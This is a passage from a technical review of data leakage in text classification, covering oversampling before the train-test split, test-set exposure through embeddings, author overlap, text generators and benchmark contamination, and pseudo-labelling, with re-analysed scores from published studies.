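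Santos and colleagues also reviewed whether other researchers had split their data before oversampling. Researchers studying class imbalance itself almost always split first. Those using oversampling to solve a practical problem more often mistakenly oversampled first, perhaps because they saw it as routine data preparation to finish before modelling.

*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues, 2020) is about predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, for which many studies had reported near-perfect results. According to Roy's summary, applying SMOTE before the split put close neighbours in both the training and test sets and artificially raised test accuracy.

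Oversampling before splitting can produce a high score even when there is nothing to learn. Tupkušić and Blagus ran simulations in which the two classes did not differ, so no model could do better than chance. When they oversampled first, models still scored well. The scores were more inflated when the rare class was smaller, when there were fewer examples and when each example had more variables. Small text datasets often have all three properties, and a text classifier may use thousands of word features. The simulations used only regularised regression, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a modern text classifier.

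Part of the rise in F1 occurs because balancing the classes before the split also balances the test set, which alone raises F1 on the rare class. Tupkušić and Blagus isolated this effect by undersampling, which balances the classes by deleting examples of the common class and so creates no copies. Undersampling before the split generally left AUC correct but still inflated F1.

Roy's churn study makes it possible to estimate the two parts. The task was to predict which of 7,043 telecom customers would leave, and 27% of them did. Averaged over ten types of model and 15 random splits, F1 for departing customers was 83.9% with SMOTE before the split and 57.9% with SMOTE after it, a difference of 26 points. (Roy's headline figure of 13.1 points also averages in runs with class weighting. This method gives errors on the rare class more weight and creates no new examples, so it showed almost no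 inflation.)

Judging from the average accuracy and F1 in the correct order, the models found about 60% of the departing customers and wrongly flagged about 17% of the others. On a balanced test set, these rates would give an F1 of about 68%. The balanced test set therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 26 points. The other 16 come from related rows on both sides of the split and possibly from synthetic test customers being easier to classify than real ones.

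The comparison can also be complicated by a change of metric. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) re-examined two studies that sorted 400 patients into seven types of migraine, with between 14 and 247 patients in each class. The original studies had used SMOTE before the split and reported accuracies from 88% to 99.7%. Without leakage or augmentation, the best of their models had a macro F1 of 0.803. As the paper warns, the difference between 99.7% and 0.803 doesn't measure inflation, because accuracy counts every patient equally while macro F1 counts every class equally.

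Their comparison of models with and without SMOTE is more informative, because it uses the same metric and cross-validation procedure throughout. When they applied SMOTE only to the training folds, macro F1 fell for six of the eight models. For the neural network behind the 99.7% figure, it fell from 0.803 to 0.702. Oversampling before the split can therefore both exaggerate a model's quality and lead a team to adopt an augmentation method that makes the model worse.

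## Published text-classification scores that leakage inflated

The best-known inflated scores in text classification are on Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset of about 16,000 tweets, each labelled racist, sexist or neither. Several neural networks had an F1 of about 80% on this dataset, but Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017) reported 93% in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, and Agrawal and Awekar (2018) reported 94% in *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*.

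Arango and colleagues set out to replicate both results and then test the models on other tweets. When they read the code, they found that each method leaked test data in a way that its paper didn't make clear. They first ran each method unchanged, which reproduced the high scores, and then fixed the leak and reran it with the same model settings. Some tweets were no longer on Twitter, so they used the remaining 14,949.

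### Word embeddings learned from test tweets

The best method in Badjatiya and colleagues' paper first trains a neural network to classify the tweets. During training, the network adjusts its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. The method then averages the embeddings of the words in each tweet and trains a second classifier, made of decision trees, on these averages.

Cross-validation covered only the second step. In each round, the decision trees trained on nine tenths of the tweets and classified the rest, but the network had already learned its embeddings from all the tweets and their labels. Suppose a word occurs in only one tweet, which is labelled "sexist". Training the network on that tweet shifts the word's embedding towards values associated with that label. When the tweet later appears in the test fold, the average of its word embeddings still contains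 information about its label. Searching the decision trees' training data for copies of test tweets would not reveal this leak, because the trees never train on a test tweet.

| Class | F1, embeddings from all tweets | F1, embeddings from training tweets | Recall, embeddings from all tweets | Recall, embeddings from training tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 96.1% | 88.1% | 96.8% | 94.7% |
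| **Racist** | 94.0% | 70.2% | 93.5% | 64.0% |
| **Sexist** | 89.3% | 60.9% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| **Macro average** | 93.1% | 73.1% | 92.6% | 68.9% |

Leakage inflated macro F1 by 20 points. Class proportions are the same in both runs, so they can't explain the difference. The corrected embeddings were trained on a tenth less data, but that is unlikely to matter much. Most of the loss is in recall, and without the leak the classifier misses more than half of the sexist tweets. A pseudo-labelling teacher trained on evaluation labels can cause a similar leak, though we can't infer the size of its effect from this case.

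The original results contained warning signs. The network on its own had an F1 of 80.4%, and averaging its embeddings raised this to 93.0%, even though averaging discards word order. The method also worked much better when the embeddings started as random numbers (93.0%) than when they started from GloVe (84.8%), a ready-made set learned from two billion tweets. Badjatiya and colleagues called this difference surprising. The leak may explain it, because embeddings that start as random numbers contain only what the network learns from the labelled tweets.

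Badjatiya's paper reports F1 averaged over the classes and weighted by class size. By that measure, the corrected method scores 80.7%, about the same as the network alone and slightly below the 81.6% that the paper gives for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The two versions of the dataset differ a little, so one-point gaps are not meaningful. However, the correction reduces the paper's claimed advantage over the previous best method from about 18 points to about five.

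### Hateful tweets tripled before the split

Agrawal and Awekar used a bidirectional neural network and tripled the hateful tweets to balance the classes. They wrote that they did this "in the training data", but in their code the tripling comes before the split, so nearly every hateful test tweet had a copy in training. When Arango and colleagues moved the tripling after the split, macro F1 fell from 94.5% to 79.6%.

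Roy criticises audits of SMOTE for not separating the timing of the balancing from its type. This comparison avoids that problem because both runs triple the hateful tweets. But changing when the tripling happens also changes the test set. Hateful tweets make up 32% of the original data and 59% of the tripled data, so some of the 15 points come from the different class proportions rather than from copied tweets.

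The number can be estimated from the corrected model's precision and recall and the class sizes, which together nearly determine how many tweets of each class the model assigned to each other class. Tripling the counts for hateful tweets gives the score the same model would get on a test set with its hateful tweets tripled but no copies of them in training. The middle column shows this estimate.

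| Class | F1, tripled before the split | F1, corrected model on a tripled test set (estimate) | F1, tripled after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 93.4% | 81% | 88.3% |
| **Racist** | 95.4% | 84% | 75.0% |
| **Sexist** | 94.6% | 83% | 75.5% |
| **Macro average** | 94.5% | 82% | 79.6% |

Class proportions account for about 3 of the 15 points of inflation in macro F1. They affect individual classes more, but they raise F1 for the two hateful classes and lower it for "neither", so most of the effect cancels out in the average. If a paper reported F1 only for the hateful classes, its scores would be inflated by about 20 points, with 7 to 9 of those coming from class proportions.

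The copies may not explain all of the other 12 points. Recall on "neither" tweets also fell, from 91.7% to 86.5%, although nobody had copied these tweets and recall doesn't depend on class proportions. Variation between training runs could partly explain this drop.

### Replications on cyberbullying data

Agrawal and Awekar tested their method on two other datasets. One has 12,000 posts from the question-and-answer site Formspring, of which 825 are bullying. The other has over 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which 13,590 are personal attacks. The table shows their results with random starting embeddings.

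| Class | Recall, no oversampling | Recall, oversampled | F1, no oversampling | F1, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formspring, bullying** | 40% | 98% | 44% | 90% |
| **Twitter, racist** | 73% | 98% | 70% | 96% |
| **Twitter, sexist** | 64% | 97% | 65% | 93% |
| **Wikipedia, attack** | 74% | 91% | 76% | 88% |

These differences include both inflation and any real benefit of oversampling. The difference is largest for Formspring, which Agrawal and Awekar took as a sign that oversampling helps most when a class has few examples. Memorisation would produce the same pattern. With three copies and five-fold cross-validation, 96% of the bullying posts in each test fold have a copy in the training data. If the network recognised all of these and found 40% of the others, its recall would be 97.6%, almost exactly the reported figure. Recall on Wikipedia could be inflated less, because the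 network already found 74% of the attacks without oversampling.

Emmery and colleagues (2019), in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection*, could not reproduce the benefit of oversampling under stricter evaluation. They then found that every bullying post in the original code's test data also occurred in its training data. When they changed that code to oversample after the split, the effect of oversampling shrank sharply. They reported the error in March 2019, and the original researchers later confirmed it, but the public code was still unchanged that October.

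In the stricter evaluation, the network's F1 on Formspring was 36% without oversampling and 40% with it. Oversampling raised F1 on four of nine datasets and lowered it on the other five. A much simpler linear classifier, which only checks which words occur in a post, scored 45% on Formspring.

Dadvar and Eckert (2018) had reached the opposite conclusion in another replication, *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models*, writing that they had "successfully reproduced" the findings. They then applied the method to about 54,000 YouTube comments, and tripling the bullying comments raised F1 from 22% to 92%. Like Agrawal and Awekar, they wrote that they had tripled the bullying posts in the training data. However, they used the original experimental setup and pointed readers to its code, which triples the bullying posts before splitting the data. A jump of 70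 points is also hard to explain without copies in the test data. According to Arango and colleagues, a model that Dadvar and Eckert trained on tweets had an F1 of only 15% on the YouTube comments.

Rerunning the original code also repeats any leak in it. Emmery and colleagues found the error because they evaluated the method in their own setup, which split the data first. Comparing a new result with earlier ones doesn't guard against leaks either. Agrawal and Awekar cited the 93% on the Twitter data as the previous best score and reported that they had beaten it, but both scores were inflated.

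### Tweets by the same authors

After both corrections, tweets by the same person could still be in both the training and test data. This matters a great deal because very few people wrote the hateful tweets. Only eight of the dataset's 1,590 authors wrote racist tweets, and one of the eight wrote more than 90% of them. Another author wrote at least 40% of the sexist tweets.

Arango and colleagues imagine a classifier that can only recognise these two people. It labels the first person's tweets "racist", the second person's "sexist" and all others "neither". They put its F1 at 87%. Judging from the shares they use, this is the average weighted by class size, and macro F1 is about 84%, which is still higher than the corrected models' 73.1% and 79.6%. In principle, a model could therefore have reached the corrected scores by learning how these two people write.

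To test this, they made three splits in which no author had tweets on both sides, and merged the racist and sexist tweets into one hateful class. They also trained both models on the whole dataset and tested them on 9,000 tweets from a SemEval 2019 research competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women.

| Test | Measure | Embedding method | Oversampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
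| **New authors, same dataset** | Macro F1 | 43.9% | 34.9% |
| | Recall, hateful | 15.4% | 3.5% |
| **SemEval tweets** | Macro F1 | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| | Recall, hateful | 12.5% | 13.2% |

The models missed most hateful tweets by new authors. Judging from the class sizes in the three splits, a classifier that never labelled anything hateful would average a macro F1 of about 32%, so the oversampling method scored barely higher.

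The difference between 73.1 and 43.9 does not measure the inflation, because the task changed from three classes to two and the hateful share of the test sets ranges from 33% to 66%. The main author of racist tweets was always in the training set, so the models learned largely from one person's racist tweets and then had to find mostly sexist tweets by other people. In one split, a single author wrote most of the hateful test tweets. These results are good evidence that the models depended on particular authors, but the exact size of the drop reflects a handful of people.

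A harder split can lower scores even when the easier one had no leak. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) describes two ways of making a test set deliberately different from the training data, and both lowered the performance of language models on two other hate-speech datasets. The low SemEval scores are also hard to attribute to leakage alone, because the SemEval organisers chose and labelled their tweets differently.

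Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class and added hateful tweets by many other authors from a second dataset. With no author on both sides of the split, macro F1 was 78.4% for the embedding method and 75.8% for the oversampling method. They conclude that training data from a wider range of authors helps models generalise.

This conclusion is plausible, but a shortcut may also have inflated the new scores. About half of the hateful tweets now came from the second dataset, which contributed only hateful tweets. A model could therefore identify many hateful tweets by recognising which dataset they came from, for example from their topics or vocabulary.

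Scores improved much less on SemEval, where this shortcut does not help. Macro F1 rose to 51.6% and 54.1% for the two models. F1 on hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% and 62%, but much of the apparent improvement came from labelling more tweets hateful. Because 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, labelling every tweet hateful would give an F1 of 59%. Overall accuracy fell from about 60% to 52% and 56%.

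### Repeated text without augmentation

Text can also appear in both the training and test sets without augmentation. These cases help show how much a model gains from having seen a test text before, but they don't measure the effect of augmentation.

Some published results don't allow the effect of leakage to be isolated. *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020) tested methods for deciding whether a report in a software project describes a bug, and could not match the scores in earlier papers. Leakage is a possible cause, because earlier researchers had split each project's reports between training and test data, and some had ignored the reports' dates. But the new study also used more data and a different setup, and it doesn't give two scores that differ only in whether there was leakage.

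Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, measured overlap between the training and test texts in several public datasets. They matched each test text to the training text with the most similar words, then trained BERT, a widely used language model, and compared its scores at different degrees of similarity. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, accuracy was 85.0% in the least similar group and 96.8% in the most similar one, but these groups contain only 1.1% and 3.5% of the test sentences. When they divided the test set into four equal parts by similarity, accuracy was 92.8%, 93.2%, 94.1% and 92.9%, which is almost no effect.

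Their other text-classification dataset, BC3ACT, is about interactions between proteins. As similarity increased, F1 rose from 56.4% to 63.0%, but accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.5%. Differences in class proportions between the groups may explain the conflict. The similarity measure is also crude. It ignores common words, so it treats "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as a perfect match, although they express opposite opinions. A model that had memorised the first would probably do worse on the second.

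Elangovan and colleagues found a much clearer effect in a different task, relation extraction, which here meant predicting whether a text reports that two proteins interact. In the AIMed dataset, a sentence that names three proteins can appear several times, each time with a different pair marked. The dataset therefore resembles an augmented one, except that versions of the same sentence can have different labels. With a random split, three models had F1 scores of 71.7%, 69.9% and 77.9%. When all examples from each document were kept on the same side of the split, each score fell by 13 to 14 points.

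The largest study of repeated text in classification, *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026), covers company and government purchases. It used 1.26 million records from the states of California and Washington. The task is to assign a product code to a short description such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so after a random split about 61% of test descriptions also occurred in the training data. Gupta compared the random split with a group split that kept identical descriptions together and a time split that tested on later purchases. The table shows accuracy for the most detailed product codes.

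| Data | Model | Random split | Group split | Time split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Naive Bayes | 45.9% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| | Nearest neighbour | 43.0% | 34.5% | 35.2% |
| | DistilBERT | 43.8% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| **Washington** | Naive Bayes | 78.9% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| | Nearest neighbour | 87.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% |
| | DistilBERT | 87.1% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

Naive Bayes and nearest neighbour work from word frequencies here, while DistilBERT is a small pre-trained language model. Across all levels of detail, the random split raised the accuracy of the word-based models by 0.8 to 8.6 points compared with the group split. Nearest neighbour gained the most, as expected of a method that looks up the most similar training example. DistilBERT gained 3.4 points in California and 4.1 in Washington. Gupta concludes that there is no standard correction readers could subtract from a published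 score. Earlier papers on the task described their splits too briefly to show how inflated their results were.

These gains are smaller than comparing repeated and new descriptions within the random split would suggest. On the California data, naive Bayes classified 56.0% of the repeated descriptions correctly and 31.9% of the new ones. About 58% of the test descriptions were also in its training data. Multiplying the 24-point gap by this share predicts an inflation of 14 points, but the measured inflation was 5.1 points.

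The calculation assumes that repeated and new descriptions are equally hard to classify apart from the repetition, which is probably wrong because frequently bought items may be easier to classify even the first time they appear. Gupta adds that grouping identical descriptions leaves a more varied training set, which helps the model, and that near-duplicates can still end up on both sides of the split.

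A working system also receives descriptions that were in its training data, so not all of these repeats are leakage. In the time split, 42% to 46% of the test descriptions also occurred in earlier purchases. The time split is therefore the fairer comparison for an organisation that will keep classifying its own purchases. Compared with it, the random split inflated the naive Bayes score by 4.9 points in California but only 0.4 in Washington. The group split is more relevant to descriptions that are new to the organisation.

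The leak also affected which model looked best. On the Washington data, nearest neighbour and DistilBERT were nearly tied under the random split, but DistilBERT was about 3.5 points ahead under both the group split and the time split. A team using the random split might have chosen nearest neighbour, the simpler model, to reduce computing costs without knowing that it scored lower under the other two splits.

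Gupta compared the estimates for new descriptions with results from a commercial product that looks up known descriptions and uses a model only for the rest. Human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the model's 1,084 suggestions. This is close to naive Bayes's 31.9% on new descriptions in the California data, and far below its overall score of 45.9%. The agreement is encouraging, but Gupta founded the company that makes the product, and no outsider checked the figures. Customers also used their own product categories, and their acceptance rates differed by about nine points, so some of the close match may be luck.

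## Text generators that have seen the evaluation data

A team can split its messages correctly, augment only the 800 training messages and still have a leak, because the model that generates the new texts may have seen the validation messages. The team may have fitted this generator on all its labelled messages or put validation messages in the prompt, or the generator may have been trained on the dataset before the project began. As with the word embeddings learned from test tweets, the leak can occur even if the classifier's training file contains no evaluation text.

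### Generators fitted on all the labelled data

Some augmentation methods first fine-tune a model, or train it further, on the team's own texts. A masked-word model such as BERT predicts a hidden word from the words around it. If the team fine-tunes it on labelled messages with the label included in the input, it learns to suggest words that suit the class. The team then hides a few words in each training message and has the model fill them in. A generative language model writes whole messages instead. The team fine-tunes it on pairs of a label and a message, then gives it a label and samples as many new messages as it needs.

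Suppose the team fits either model on all 1,000 messages because more text makes a better generator. If the word "locker" occurs only in validation messages, and most of those are complaints, the model learns to associate the word with complaints and may write it into new training complaints. The classifier then learns the same association and labels the validation messages about lockers correctly. The team can't detect this leak from source identifiers, because each altered text still carries the identifier of a training message.

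In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated texts reveal what the generator was trained on. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on SST-2 (film-review sentences) or AG News (news articles in four categories), adding each of a set of extra texts with a probability of one half. They then sampled new labelled texts from the model and, using only these, tried to work out which extra texts they had added, for example by measuring how similar each one was to its closest generated texts. The AUC was 0.71 for SST-2 and 0.66 for AG News, clearly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

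This was a privacy test and did not measure classifier scores. The added texts also occurred several times in the fine-tuning data, which makes them easier to detect than a validation message that occurs once. But unusual texts left weaker traces in the generated data than ordinary ones, even though the model memorised the unusual texts better. Validation messages are mostly ordinary, so a generator is more likely to echo them.

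A team can check whether the generator has learned from the validation set by keeping a second group of real messages away from both the generator and the classifier. If the generated texts are clearly closer to the validation messages than to this group, it probably has. To measure how much this inflates the validation score, the team can refit the generator on only the 800 training messages, generate new texts and retrain the classifier. The change in the score will also include a small effect from giving the generator a fifth less data.

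The remedy is to fit the generator on only the 800 training messages. If the team needs held-out texts to decide when to stop fitting, those should also come from the 800. Refitting a large language model in every round of cross-validation takes a lot of compute, so a single fixed split may be more practical.

### Prompts that contain validation examples

Many teams give a general-purpose language model a few example messages and ask for more like them, instead of fitting their own generator. If someone copies five clear complaints from the validation file into the prompt, perhaps because that file has the most reliable labels, the generated complaints will resemble those five in content and wording.

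In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write 12.3 million maths problems for training small models. Each prompt contained a question from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and asked for ten similar problems with solutions. About a third of the generated problems came from versions of GSM8K questions with irrelevant information added. The training set has 7,473 questions, so each one led to about 1,600 new problems on average. Taking the prompt questions from the training set is the safe procedure, because a test question used in the prompts would have led to about as many new problems.

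A prompt can also leak information without quoting any validation messages. Suppose a team member reads the validation errors, notices that the classifier misses complaints about parcel lockers, and asks the language model for fifty such complaints. The new training texts then target known validation messages. The team can use the same technique safely if it finds the errors by cross-validation on the 800 training messages. Chat interfaces can also leak validation data, because earlier messages in a conversation usually remain part of the model's input. If a colleague has pasted validation messages into a conversation, the team should start a new conversation to generate training texts.

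One warning sign is generated text that repeats details found only in the validation set, such as a street name or an unusual product. To prevent the leak, a script should draw the prompt's examples from the training file. It should also save the examples' source identifiers, the full prompt and the model version. If nobody recorded where the examples came from, it is usually easiest to discard the generated texts and make new ones.

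### Language models that have seen the benchmark

A language model can leak evaluation data from its original training even when the prompts contain none of it. GPT-3.5 may have been trained on GSM8K's test questions found online, even though Liu and colleagues used only training questions in their prompts. *TAGAL* (2025), a study of generating tabular data, states that language models have probably been trained on popular test data, and that knowledge of similar datasets may help them generate data. Using such background knowledge is legitimate as long as it does not include the test items.

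Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, describe a way to check whether a language model has seen a dataset. They gave a model the name of the dataset, the split, the first part of a text and its label if it had one, and asked for the rest exactly as it appears in the dataset. They tried ten texts per split and counted the split as contaminated if at least one completion matched exactly or at least two matched closely. GPT-4 showed signs of having seen the AG News test set and two datasets for other language tasks. When they deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on AG News and two other datasets, the check detected all three.

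An exact completion of a long, distinctive text is strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the training data was free of test material. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that a model trained on reworded test items will not complete the originals. A provider's filters may also stop a model from reproducing texts it has memorised.

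Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, measured how exposure affects a language model's own accuracy on two text-classification datasets, SST-2 and LIAR2, which contains short statements with six levels of truthfulness. They trained several models further on related papers and articles or on texts from the datasets themselves. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

| Dataset | Model | No added text | Related papers and articles | Benchmark texts without labels |
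|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | InstructLM-1.3B | 29.2% | 39.2% | 94.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 73.2% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| **LIAR2** | InstructLM-1.3B | 15.6% | 24.3% | 29.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.3% | 28.8% | 31.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.3% | 29.0% | 30.4% |

The 65-point rise on SST-2 started from 29.2%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The model was probably failing to give usable answers, and part of the gain came from learning how to answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could already do the task, gained only about two points, though it may also have seen SST-2 before the experiment. On LIAR2, most of the improvement came from related text that contained no benchmark items, and the benchmark's own texts added only one to five points more.

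These models classified the texts themselves. Neither this experiment nor the completion test measured how a language model's memorisation of a dataset affects the score of a classifier trained on texts the model generates. That effect is probably smaller than the effect on the language model's own score, since only part of what the model memorised will reach the generated texts, but these results don't show how much smaller.

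The safest remedy is to evaluate on texts that the generator cannot have seen, either because they were written after its training data were collected or because they have never been published. A company's internal complaints are usually unpublished. A dataset's release date doesn't show when its texts were written, since a dataset released this year may contain posts from ten years ago. A team that switches to a newer generator has to check the dates again. Teams should also avoid sending validation messages to an online model whose provider may use them for training.

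A team that has to report results on an old public benchmark can also collect a small set of new texts and measure the gain from generated data on both. If adding generated texts raises macro F1 by six points on the benchmark but only two on the new texts, the difference suggests a leak, although the generated texts may also suit the benchmark's older topics better.

### Training on reworded test items

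Generators often return paraphrases instead of exact copies, so the size of these leaks depends on how much a model gains from training on a reworded test item. Most of the evidence comes from language models that answer questions or write code, not from text classifiers.

Yang and colleagues had a language model reword benchmark test items and checked that string matching no longer linked them to the originals. They trained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the reworded items and tested them on the originals. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K and HumanEval (programming tasks).

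| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on reworded test items | Trained on exact test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| **GSM8K** | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| **HumanEval** | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

These scores were comparable to GPT-4's. Rewording preserved between 69% and 93% of the gain from exact copies. Larger changes preserved less of it. Translating the HumanEval tasks from Python into C raised the score only to 48.2%.

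This experiment shows how large the effect can get rather than how large it usually is, because the training data covered the whole test set and the MMLU models were trained on that data for 16 epochs. No test items were left out of the training data for comparison, so some of the gain may come from learning the question type. In text classification, that kind of learning is the normal purpose of training, so only the additional gain on items whose copies or paraphrases were in the training data counts as leakage.

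Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, trained models on general instructions mixed with some benchmark items, each repeated three times. They compared these models with clean ones on the leaked items, on reworded versions of those items, and on other items from the same benchmark. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Model | Gain on leaked items | Gain on reworded items | Gain on other items |
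|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | Mistral | 44.1 points | 44.1 points | 6.9 points |
| | Qwen2.5 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 7.1 |
| | Llama 3 | 34.5 | 33.6 | 12.0 |
| **TruthfulQA** | Mistral | 68.9 | 72.2 | 59.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 31.3 |
| | Llama 3 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 47.6 |

Rewording hardly reduced the benefit of having seen an item. Seen items gained 13 to 37 points more than other items on MMLU, but only 4 to 13 more on TruthfulQA, where the models apparently learned something that helped with most questions. The models were trained on exact items and tested on reworded ones, which is the reverse of what happens when paraphrases enter a training set. The results still suggest that a model can recognise an item's meaning in different words.

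In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) put reworded test items in the training data, as augmentation does. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that is worded differently from a test item but equivalent in content, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination.

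Researchers split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on duplicates of one half. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, ZebraLogic uses logic puzzles, and MBPP has short Python tasks. The table shows accuracy first on the half with duplicates in training, then on the other half. Ranges cover different ways of making the duplicates or choosing the similar items.

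| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| **Exact copies** | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| **Semantic duplicates** | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| **Merely similar items** | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

The results differ sharply between benchmarks. On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves of the test set, as much as exact copies did. On ZebraLogic they barely helped, and one method of generating them lowered accuracy. Olmo 3's earlier training data already included about half of the ZebraLogic test set, so many items in the second half were not new to the model. On MBPP, exact copies mainly improved accuracy on the copied items, while semantic duplicates improved it on both halves.

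The last row is a control in which Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the items in its training data that were most similar to the test items without being duplicates. Accuracy hardly rose, and they conclude that a similar topic alone does not explain the gains. This control is weak for MuSR because Olmo 3's training data contained nothing much like a MuSR problem. Even the closest items had a similarity of only about 0.4, where identical texts score 1. A stronger control would use new problems in the MuSR format that do not derive from any test item. Accuracy rose equally on both halves, so such problems might have helped just as much.

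They also tested a more realistic amount of contamination. In Olmo 3's training data, about 4 in 10,000 examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP task. To match this rate, they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, the gains over clean fine-tuning were as follows.

| Model | Gain on duplicated problems | Gain on other problems | Difference |
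|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3** | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| **Qwen3** | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| **Qwen3.5** | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

All of these gains undermine a benchmark meant to measure general reasoning, because they come from practice with its type of problem. The last column is closer to what counts as leakage for a text classifier. With only 125 problems in each half, differences of three to six points could be partly due to chance. Part of Olmo 3's gain also arises because the clean model's accuracy fell late in training.

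Small augmentation projects can easily exceed this level of contamination. In the earlier example, where a script made two variants of all 1,000 messages, each validation message had two variants among the 2,800 training texts, or about 7 in 10,000. The gains may differ, however, because these models trained on worked solutions, while a reworded complaint gives a classifier only a label to learn.

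### Why string matching misses this leakage

Two audits from 2026 found little verbatim overlap between synthetic text and benchmarks. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials and other formats. They flagged any document that shared ten consecutive words with a test item from their benchmarks. The worst of their own configurations had 5,991 flagged documents out of about 10.5 million, or 0.057%. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 686,000 generated textbooks for 13-word overlaps and removed 579, or about 0.08%.

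These are good reasons to think that generators rarely copy long passages from benchmarks, at least when they work from web text. They are much weaker evidence against paraphrasing, and Tao and colleagues warn that their check "does not rule out paraphrased leakage". Niklaus and colleagues found 735 flagged documents per billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the rewritten text, compared with 841 in the source. Rewriting may have removed some test items or only changed their wording, which would also lower the count.

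Complaints are often too short for a check that looks for ten-word matches. "The delivery was late and the driver was rude" has nine words, so the check would miss even an exact copy. The paraphrase "The delivery was delayed and the driver was impolite" shares at most four consecutive words with it. A shorter threshold would catch more copies but also flag many unrelated messages that use the same stock phrases.

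Comparing examples by meaning reveals much more overlap. Yang and colleagues used a language model to compare training examples with test items and found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's tasks in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP task in Olmo 3's training data, and of at least 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. They applied standard filters to these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

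The 12.8% is also a share of the test items, whereas the 0.057% is a share of the generated documents. A tiny share of a large synthetic dataset can cover an entire validation set. 0.057% of 350,000 generated messages is about 200, enough for one paraphrase of every validation message.

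## Pseudo-labelling without passing on evaluation data

Pseudo-labelling adds real texts to the training set, which avoids the risk that a generator will copy or paraphrase evaluation data. Information can still leak through the labels and the choice of texts. A teacher trained on validation labels can reproduce them in its pseudo-labels, and a pool of unlabelled messages exported from the company's archive may include the validation messages themselves.

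### Self-training step by step

Self-training is pseudo-labelling in repeated rounds. *Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training* (Karisani, 2024) describes the standard procedure. A classifier trains on the labelled texts and computes class probabilities for the unlabelled ones. The texts with the most confident predictions then join the training set, and the next round begins. The table shows this procedure for 800 training messages and a pool of 50,000 unlabelled ones.

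| Step | What the team does | How evaluation data can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train the teacher | Fits a classifier to the 800 training messages | The team fits it to all 1,000 labelled messages |
| 2. Label the pool | Uses the teacher to compute class probabilities for the 50,000 messages | The pool contains validation or test messages |
| 3. Keep confident labels | Keeps messages whose top probability is, say, 0.9 or more | The team tunes this threshold on validation scores |
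| 4. Train the student | Fits a new classifier to the 800 messages and the ones it kept | The student starts from the weights of a model that trained on validation messages |
| 5. Repeat | Uses the student as the next teacher | A leak in an early round carries over into later ones |

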